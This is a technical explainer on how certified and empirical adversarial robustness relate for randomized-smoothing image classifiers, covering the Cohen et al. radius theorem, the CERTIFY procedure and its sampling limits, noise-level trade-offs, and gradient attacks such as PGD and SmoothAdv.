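# Certified and Empirical Adversarial Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers: How the Two Measures Relate

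## What certified and empirical robustness measure

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep labelling an input correctly after someone makes a small, deliberate change to it. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Such a network can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that people cannot tell from the originals. In a well-known example, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda made a network label it a gibbon (reproduced in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022).

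Empirical robustness is the percentage of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when attacked. Certified robustness is the percentage of test images for which there is a proof that no change up to a given size can alter the label. The two percentages usually differ for the same classifier.

### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input x that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ, which is called an adversarial example. The size of δ is commonly measured by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. All the inputs within distance r of x form a ball of radius r. For an image with only two pixel values, the ℓ2 ball would be a disc and the ℓ∞ ball a square.

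Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets an attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 levels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten pixels by about 80 levels each, a hundred by about 25, or a thousand by about 8.

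The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 do not contain each other. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per image. Shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 ball allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to full brightness, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A robustness percentage therefore means little without its norm and radius. This matters because Gaussian smoothing gives guarantees in ℓ2, while much of the literature on attacks reports ℓ∞. Some alterations, such as rotating the image or putting stickers on a stop sign, fit neither ball well.

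### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

Smoothing builds a new classifier out of an existing one. The existing network is the base classifier f. To label x, one adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs f on the noisy copy, records the label, and repeats with fresh noise. The label that f returns most often is the output of the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

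The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and the top-class probability p_A is the probability that f returns its most frequent label on a noisy copy of the input.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, it typically changes a pixel value by about half its range. Moving x by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and when δ is short relative to σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can shift only a little. A label with a large enough majority at x therefore keeps a majority at every nearby point. The certified radius is the distance from x within which a proof that holds with high probability shows that g's label cannot change. This radius grows with both σ and p_A. The certificate applies only to g, so f may still be easy to fool.

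### Three accuracies and their order

For a given classifier, test set, norm and radius r, the quantity of interest is the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of norm at most r. For an input x with correct label y, the worst-case error is the maximum, over all x′ within distance r of x, of a score that is 1 if the classifier gives x′ a label other than y and 0 otherwise. The input is robust if that maximum is 0.

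This maximum can rarely be computed. The ball contains infinitely many points in thousands of dimensions, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes training a classifier to minimise the expected worst-case error as computationally intractable for modern networks. Even checking a trained network exactly is NP-complete, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in their survey *SoK*, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. When f is a neural network, nobody can compute the exact probabilities behind a smoothed classifier's vote either.

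Evaluators therefore report two substitutes. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after an attack that may move each input by at most r. It is always specific to one attack and its settings. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

The last definition requires inputs to be classified correctly because a certificate establishes only that the label will not change, and a wrong label can be just as stable as a right one. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class, with probability 0.75, for every possible input. Every input receives a certificate, but certified accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes could not exceed 10%. Users of a deployed system don't have the true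 labels that let an evaluator discard these stable errors, and they may even receive a certificate for an image that somebody has already attacked.

The three accuracies come in a fixed order, and the argument takes two steps. Suppose an input counts towards certified accuracy. Its label is correct and a proof excludes any change of label within r, so no perturbation in the ball can cause an error, and the input also counts towards true robust accuracy. Now suppose an input counts towards true robust accuracy. The classifier labels every point in the ball correctly, including whichever point the attack arrives at, so the input survives the attack. Hence

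certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The argument holds only if both measures use the same classifier, test set, norm and radius. An attack on f gives no upper limit for g, and an attack at radius 0.25 gives only a loose upper limit for radius 0.5, because the larger ball may contain more adversarial examples. For smoothed classifiers, a few false certificates could in principle also make the lower figure slightly too high. Cohen and colleagues ran their procedure so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

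Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 images at one radius. It labels 50 correctly with a large enough certificate, and 62 keep their correct label under attack. The 62 include all 50 certified images. The other 38 are not robust, because for each one the evaluator has an input within that radius that the classifier gets wrong. The remaining 12 are undecided. For each, either the attack missed an adversarial example, or none exists and the proof was too weak to show it. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 50% and 62%.

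In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) found a gap between certified and empirical robustness in their experiments and gave two possible explanations, a loose bound and attacks not yet invented. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) also warn in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* that accuracy under a specific attack can be much higher than certified accuracy. Neither observation is enough to determine how many images in a given undecided set are robust and how many are vulnerable to an unknown attack.

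Stronger attacks and better proofs can only narrow the interval for a given classifier. If a stronger attack breaks five of the 12 undecided images, the upper figure falls to 57%. If a better proof then certifies four of the remaining seven, the lower figure rises to 54%, and three images stay undecided. The true figure stays the same because the classifier has not changed. Training does change the classifier, so it can change all three accuracies. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised both the empirical and the certified figures by training the base classifier on attacks adapted to smoothing, while keeping the certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

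### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

Most strong attacks search for adversarial examples by optimisation. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label little probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the same loss. This requires full access to the network, which researchers call the white-box setting.

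The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does it in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and moves every value by the full attack budget ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

The step works well if the loss is close to linear across the ball. Where the loss curves, the gradient at x is a poor guide to the far edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes T smaller steps of size α instead, recomputing the gradient each time, and after any step that leaves the ball it returns to the nearest point inside:

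xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ),

where Π stands for that return. In the ℓ2 version each step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, in place of its sign.

Adversarial training uses such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem: choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause,

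min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of training images, the procedure attacks the current network and updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the originals. The attack only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

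Their CIFAR-10 results show how far the upper figure depends on the attack. They trained one network with seven-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and then tested it in several ways:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| FGSM (one step) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Testing the same network with FGSM alone gives a robust accuracy ten points higher than testing it with 20 steps of PGD. The network's true robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. Some later networks do better. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% for ten models from a public leaderboard, using the same data, norm and budget.

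The number of steps matters in training too. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) called this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD on the training data suddenly drops to 0% partway through single-step training. It also showed that single-step training can succeed with a suitable starting point and step size. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) showed that a random starting point does not prevent catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets. In its experiments, FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy, compared with about 50.5% for training with ten-step PGD.

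### Why researchers turned to proofs

Many defences of the 2010s looked strong until they were tested with stronger attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to obfuscated gradients. These gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, so attacks like PGD stalled even though adversarial examples were plentiful. Attacks designed to get around this defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

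Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences. This time the defenders had already tried attacks tailored to their own methods, but those attempts were incomplete. Standard test suites have since made the upper figure more dependable. The most popular, AutoAttack, combines two variants of PGD with two other kinds of attack. *RobustBench* (2020), the benchmark behind the leaderboard above, adopted it because it had exposed overestimates in almost all the original evaluations it rechecked. Even so, no number of failed attacks can prove that every perturbation would fail.

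A proof can rule out adversarial examples within a given norm and radius. Early certification methods tracked a perturbation's possible effects through the network layer by layer, or solved a relaxed optimisation problem over the network. They depended on the network's architecture, and none of them scaled to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing avoids this difficulty because its certificate uses only the labels that the base classifier f returns on noisy inputs.

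Lecuyer and colleagues produced the first such certificate, PixelDP, in 2018. It is based on differential privacy, which adds noise to computations on a database so that changing one record barely alters the distribution of results. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records, and uses the same mathematics to bound how much a small perturbation can alter the classifier's average scores. It certified 60% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. Later that year, Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the privacy argument with one based on Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and obtained larger radii from the same votes, often more than double.

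Both bounds were smaller than necessary. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues proved a larger one, used it to certify 49% accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, and showed that it is tight, meaning that no analysis using only the probabilities of f's labels around x can certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than their radius, some base classifier has exactly those probabilities and a smoothed label that changes under the perturbation.

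## Computing a certificate for a smoothed classifier

Certifying an image requires a formula that converts the base classifier's vote into a radius and a way to estimate that vote from a finite number of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues provided both, and their procedure is still the usual baseline for Gaussian smoothing.

### The radius theorem

Let c_A be the label that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, with probability p_A. Let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, the next most frequent label. According to the theorem, the smoothed classifier g returns c_A at every point x + δ for which ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

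R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation and σ is the noise level. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is at most z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that such a variable is below with probability p. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.9987) ≈ 3. Φ⁻¹(p) is negative when p is below 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

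The theorem places no conditions on f. It also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so an evaluator does not need the exact probabilities.

All the labels other than c_A share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), putting this upper bound into the formula gives the two-class form

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The two-class form needs only one probability, p_A, and gives a positive radius only when p_A is above 1/2. Its radius is never larger than that of the full formula. If p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 1.06σ and the two-class form gives 0.84σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula can certify an image even when p_A is below 1/2. With p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2, it gives 0.29σ. This helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over many labels.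 Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the two-class form, because they found that the votes not cast for c_A typically went to a single runner-up. When that happens, p_B is close to 1 − p_A and the two formulas give similar radii.

### Proof for two classes

Suppose there are only two labels, and we know only that f returns c_A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A. The proof finds the base classifier that fits this description and is least likely to return c_A on noisy copies of x + δ, then checks whether it still returns c_A more than half the time.

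1. Fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred at x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred at x + δ. Let A be the region of input space in which f returns c_A. It contains at least a share p_A of the cloud around x. The label of g survives if A also contains more than half of the cloud around x + δ.

2. To find the worst region, compare the two clouds at each point z. The density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original is exp( (2δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²) / 2σ² ). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.

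3. The worst region must hold a share p_A of the original cloud and as little as possible of the shifted one, so it consists of the points with the lowest ratios. Swapping any of these points for points outside the region, while keeping the share of the original cloud constant, can only increase the share of the shifted cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing. The points with the lowest ratios all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst-case base classifier is therefore linear.

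4. Let t be the distance from x to this boundary. Along any single direction, Gaussian noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the region holds a share Φ(t/σ) of the original cloud. Setting this equal to p_A gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

5. Moving from x to x + δ brings the centre of the cloud closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂. The region now holds a share Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ) of the shifted cloud.

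6. This share exceeds 1/2 exactly when the expression inside Φ is positive, which means when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the boundary of the worst-case classifier is 0.64 from x. After a perturbation of length 0.3, c_A still has at least 75% of the vote, and it cannot lose its majority until the perturbation reaches 0.64.

With more than two labels, the worst-case f has a second flat boundary, farther along the direction of the perturbation, beyond which it returns the runner-up. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top label's probability by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's probability by at most the same amount. The gap between these two values can therefore shrink by up to 2‖δ‖₂/σ and can first close when ‖δ‖₂ equals R, which is why the full formula for R has a factor of 1/2.

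### What tightness means

The bound is tight when only p_A and p_B are known, because the smoothed label of the worst-case classifier in the proof changes just beyond R. We can infer little from this about how close to R an attack on a particular network can succeed.

Cohen and colleagues showed that if f is a two-class linear classifier, smoothing does not change its labels, and R equals the exact distance from x to the decision boundary for every σ. They also built classifiers whose smoothed label is the same everywhere but whose certified radius can be arbitrarily small. For instance, let the input be a single number, let σ = 1, and let f return −1 between −0.613 and 0.613 and 1 everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input falls in that interval 46% of the time, and less often at any other x. So g returns 1 for every input and is robust at any distance, but p_A at x = 0 is 0.54, which gives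 a certified radius of 0.1.

### The Lipschitz form

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most L·d. Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof of the radius by showing that, for every label c, the function

x ↦ Φ⁻¹( P( f(x + η) = c ) )

is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2 distance. Step 5 of the proof above contains the same bound. The radius follows directly from it. Changing the label of g requires closing the gap Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and a perturbation of length d can shrink that gap by at most 2d/σ.

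The transformation by Φ⁻¹ allows larger certificates. Salman and colleagues also bounded the slope of the smoothed probability, at √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. A certificate based on that bound alone could never exceed about 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy received the same label. The smoothed probability changes fastest near 1/2 and must flatten out near 0 and 1, and Φ⁻¹ corrects for this. The Lipschitz form also applies to the average of any score between 0 and 1, so it covers smoothed classifiers that average a network's label probabilities instead of counting votes.

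### PREDICT and CERTIFY

In practice, an evaluator estimates the vote by sampling. Cohen and colleagues gave one algorithm for labelling an input and another for certifying it. Both have a failure rate α, usually 0.001, which limits the probability that an unlucky noise sample causes a wrong answer.

PREDICT labels n noisy copies of x and counts the votes for the two leading labels. It then calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly. If this probability is at most α, PREDICT returns the leading label, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 votes divided between two labels and α = 0.001, the leading label needs at least 67. The probability that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

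On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g mislabelled most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 votes. An attacker can also exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot change the label g assigns, but it may bring the vote so close to even that PREDICT abstains most of the time.

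CERTIFY needs a more precise estimate and works in four steps:

1. Label a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as a guess at c_A.
2. Label n fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the number k that receive the guessed label.
3. Calculate a lower bound L on p_A from k and n.
4. If L is above 1/2, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(L). Otherwise abstain.

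The second step uses fresh copies because chance tends to inflate the winning label's share of the first vote, so reusing the same copies would overstate its probability. If the first step guesses the wrong label, the guarantee still holds, and CERTIFY usually abstains because that label lacks a majority among the fresh votes.

For the third step, Cohen and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method for estimating an unknown proportion. L is the smallest value of p_A that would produce k or more agreeing votes out of n with probability above α. Smaller values are ruled out because they make a count that high too unlikely. If the sampling were repeated many times, the true p_A would be at least L in all but a fraction α of the repetitions, for any network and image.

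CERTIFY abstains more often than PREDICT because it requires a majority of all votes, not just a clear lead. If the top label has 40% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, PREDICT returns the top label but CERTIFY abstains, which counts as a failure at every radius. Salman and colleagues measured how often CERTIFY abstained on CIFAR-10 images for the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. The rate was 8.0% for the classifier with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 29.5% for the one with the best at radius 1.25.

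The failure rate applies to each image separately. On a test set of 10,000 images, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that turns the reported percentage into a lower bound on the share of test images that are robust. If 49% of 500 images are certified, the corrected figure is at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. They considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their results. Sampling the test images adds more uncertainty. A random sample of 500, which they used for ImageNet, has a margin of error of about four percentage points when the result is near 50%.

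### A worked example and the sampling ceiling

If σ = 0.25, n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and 99,000 of the votes agree, the observed share is 0.99 and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 ≈ 0.57. Using the observed share, without allowing for chance, would give 0.58. Making α a thousand times smaller would reduce the radius by less than 1%. A narrow majority of 60,000 votes would give a radius of only 0.06.

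Now suppose that all 100,000 votes agree. The true p_A might be 1, in which case R would be infinite, but a finite sample cannot establish that. If p_A were α^(1/n), a unanimous vote would still occur with probability α, so L cannot be higher than this value. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

In the example α^(1/n) is about 0.99993 and the ceiling is about 3.81σ, or 0.95. It rises very slowly with the number of votes:

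| Votes (n) | Ceiling, α = 0.001 | Ceiling at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 |

Small samples also reduce radii that are already below the ceiling. The radius is 0.34 when 99 of 100 votes agree, but 0.57 when 99,000 of 100,000 do.

The ceiling explains why graphs of certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows and then drop suddenly to zero. The drop comes from the number of votes, and an attacker may be no more successful just beyond it than just before it. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) traces part of the problem to the Clopper–Pearson bound. When p_A is above α^(1/n), the bound is never wrong, even though the evaluator has accepted a failure rate of α. Voráček adds a random number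 to the calculation to make the failure rate exactly α for every p_A, and proves that no valid bound can do better. For a unanimous vote, the improvement is usually small. In the example above, a random draw near the middle of its range raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

### Choosing the noise level

For a fixed p_A, the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) grows with the noise level σ, but more noise also hides more of the image's content, so f makes more mistakes and p_A falls. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet network for each noise level and certified each with 100,000 votes per image. In the table below, accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy without an attack.

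| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

No single noise level is best at every radius. The classifier with σ = 0.25 is the most accurate at radius 0.5, but it cannot certify anything at radius 1.0 because the largest radius it can certify is 0.95. Reaching 12% certified accuracy at radius 3.0 requires σ = 1.00, which lowers clean accuracy from 67% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls similarly, from 77% at σ = 0.25 to 47% at σ = 1.00. A curve that takes the best result at each radius combines several classifiers, but a user can deploy only one at a time.

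The ceiling also helps check published figures. The summary table in the paper by Cohen and colleagues lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but with 100,000 votes that noise level cannot certify any radius above 1.91. The paper's detailed results correctly list the figure under σ = 1.00.

The number of pixels affects how much noise can be added to an image, although it does not appear in the formula. A larger image shows the same object over more pixels, so the object stays recognizable under noise that would obscure it in a smaller version. Higher resolution therefore allows a larger σ and larger certified radii.

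The base classifier must also handle noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues used Gaussian training, which trains the network on noisy copies of the images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that, at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, standard certification returned the correct label for 63.4% of images with a network trained on noisy images, and for 8.4% with a network trained only on clean ones. Other training methods can raise p_A further without changing CERTIFY.

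### The cost of certification and ways to reduce it

With 100,000 votes, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a single graphics card of the time. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying the 50,000 images usually used to test ImageNet classifiers would take more than 1,500 hours at that rate. Labelling is much faster than certifying, and PREDICT with 100 votes took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

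The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer votes and accept smaller radii. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured the loss on the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues using the average certified radius, which is the mean over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.25, it was 0.385 with 10,000 votes, 0.319 with 1,000 and 0.203 with 100. Across noise levels, going from 10,000 votes to 1,000 reduced the average by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. They also derived a rule of thumb for networks whose p_A is mostly above 0.8, in which the fraction of the average radius lost is about 1.64 · z/√n, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. This comes to 16% for 1,000 votes and 1.6% for 100,000. Certificates from fewer votes are as reliable as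 those from larger samples, but the largest radius they can certify is smaller, which the average doesn't show.

An evaluator who needs certified accuracy at only one radius r can reduce the computation further. For each image, the evaluator then only has to decide whether p_A exceeds Φ(r/σ), and a few hundred votes are enough for most images. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, the evaluator cannot validly stop as soon as the answer looks clear, because each extra check of the votes adds another chance of error. Voráček replaced the bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability 1 − α, so the evaluator can check after every vote.

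One of his versions imagines a gambler who bets on each vote, at odds that would be fair if p_A had some particular value. In a fair game, the probability of ever multiplying the starting stake by 1/α is at most α. If the gambler's money grows that much, the evaluator can rule out that value of p_A. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this method needed an average of 531 votes per image to decide robustness at radius 0.5 and 2,130 at radius 2.0, instead of the usual 100,000. The guarantee is no weaker, because the method has the same failure rate as CERTIFY and still samples the labels of f. But it only decides whether the image can be certified at the chosen radius, and does not measure how much further the image could be certified.

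Other methods avoid sampling for each new image. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, but without a formal guarantee that the predictions are right. Park and colleagues added a guarantee to this approach. They use a surrogate network to estimate p_A from the clean image in a single pass, compare its estimates with sampled lower bounds on a separate set of images, and choose a safety margin large enough to cover nearly all the overestimates. The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(estimate − margin). Certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that obtained by sampling a fixed number of votes, up to 10,000 per image. Preparing the surrogate requires sampling, so the method saves computation only after about 100,000 images.

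The guarantee is weaker than CERTIFY's because it holds on average over images drawn from the same source as those used to set the margin, whereas CERTIFY's holds for each image individually. An attacker could look for an image on which the surrogate overestimates p_A by more than the margin. The method is therefore better suited to evaluation on an ordinary test set than to deployment, where images may have been altered.

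Lin and colleagues replaced the noisy copies with an approximation. They treat the network as roughly linear around x, derive an approximate distribution for its output probabilities under noise, and draw the 100,000 votes from that distribution. This cut certification time on their hardware from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image. But the lower bound applies to the approximate distribution, which may differ from the real vote of f by any amount. The results suggest that the difference can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 75.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5, which would require p_A to be at least 0.977 on three quarters of the images. Sampling the real votes certified 0.0% at that radius. The faster method's figure is therefore not a certified accuracy for g and cannot serve as a lower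 limit on true robust accuracy.

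## Attacking a smoothed classifier

An attack must target the smoothed classifier g, not just the base classifier f, to give a useful upper bound on true robust accuracy. PGD needs a loss that changes gradually with the input, but g's label stays constant across a region and then switches abruptly. Even with full access to f, an attacker has to choose a smooth substitute for g's vote and estimate its gradient from noisy copies of the input. A poor substitute or a poor gradient estimate makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

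### The SmoothAdv objective

A neural network computes a probability for every label and returns the label with the highest one. Let F(x)_y be the probability it computes for the correct label y. Averaging this over the noise gives a soft version of the smoothed classifier, G(x)_y = E[F(x + η)_y], which has a usable gradient. Salman and colleagues attack G in place of g. Their attack, SmoothAdv, searches within distance ε of x for the point x′ that maximises

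−log E[ F(x′ + η)_y ].

Cohen and colleagues had earlier attacked a smoothed classifier with a similar objective, in which the logarithm comes before the average:

E[ −log F(x′ + η)_y ].

The order matters because a logarithm exaggerates very small probabilities. Suppose there are two labels and two noisy copies, and the attacker is choosing between perturbations A and B. The table shows the probability of the correct label on each copy and the value of each objective, using natural logarithms.

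| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average of −log | −log of average | Copies mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.80 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2 of 2 |

The average loss is much higher for A because the network is extremely confident in the wrong label on copy 2. But that copy counts for only one vote, and the network still classifies copy 1 correctly. The SmoothAdv loss is higher for B, which makes the network misclassify both copies.

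The gradients differ in the same way. At A, the average-loss gradient gives copy 2 about ten times as much weight as copy 1, although the classifier already mislabels copy 2. The SmoothAdv gradient gives copy 1 about 90 times as much weight as copy 2, so the next step mainly targets copy 1, whose vote the attacker still needs.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their attack's objective, the average loss, was not what an attacker cares about. The attack used 20 steps with 1,000 noise samples each. Salman and colleagues attribute its poor results to the objective, but the evidence for this is indirect because the attack was on an ImageNet classifier and SmoothAdv was tested mainly on CIFAR-10.

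Many later papers describe attacks on randomised classifiers as "expectation over transformation", or EOT, which means averaging over the classifier's random choices. The name does not specify what the attacker averages. *VideoPure* (2025) averages the gradients of the loss, and *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) averages the loss. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, average the network's raw scores before calculating the loss. None of these is the SmoothAdv objective, so a report of an EOT attack should give the formula.

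SmoothAdv only approximates an attack on the vote. If the correct label's probabilities on three noisy copies are 0.51, 0.51 and 0, their average is 0.34 and G may return a wrong label, but g returns the correct one by two votes to one. An evaluator must therefore check every attacked image against the actual vote. Salman and colleagues note that sharpening F's probabilities towards 0 and 1 would bring G closer to g but make the optimisation harder. They leave open whether this would produce a stronger attack.

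### One step of the attack

SmoothAdv usually runs as PGD with m noise samples per gradient. One step works as follows:

1. Draw noise samples η₁, …, ηₘ from N(0, σ²I) and add each one to the current point x′.
2. Run the network on the m noisy copies and average the probabilities of the correct label y.
3. Take −log of that average and compute its gradient with respect to x′.
4. Use this gradient for an ordinary ℓ2 PGD step, which scales it to a fixed length and keeps x′ within ε of x.

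Salman and colleagues set the step length to 2ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With ε = 0.5 and T = 20, each step is 0.05 long, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and continue along it. They reuse the same noise samples at every step, which they expect to stabilise the search.

The gradient in step 3 is the plug-in estimate

∇ₓ′ [ −log( (1/m) · Σᵢ F(x′ + ηᵢ)_y ) ].

The estimate is biased because the logarithm of a sample average does not, on average, equal the logarithm of the true mean. The bias shrinks as m grows, and it does little harm in ℓ2 PGD because the logarithm only divides the gradient by the average probability, and step 4 discards the gradient's length. The remaining error is in the gradient's direction, and more samples reduce it.

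Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, gives a second way to estimate the gradient of G:

∇ₓ′ G(x′)_y = E[ (η/σ²) · F(x′ + η)_y ].

This estimate is unbiased and needs no gradient of F. The attacker adds noise to the input, measures the probability of the correct label, and weights each noise vector by that probability. The method also works with the label that f returns in place of F, so the attacker can target g directly, without the soft approximation.

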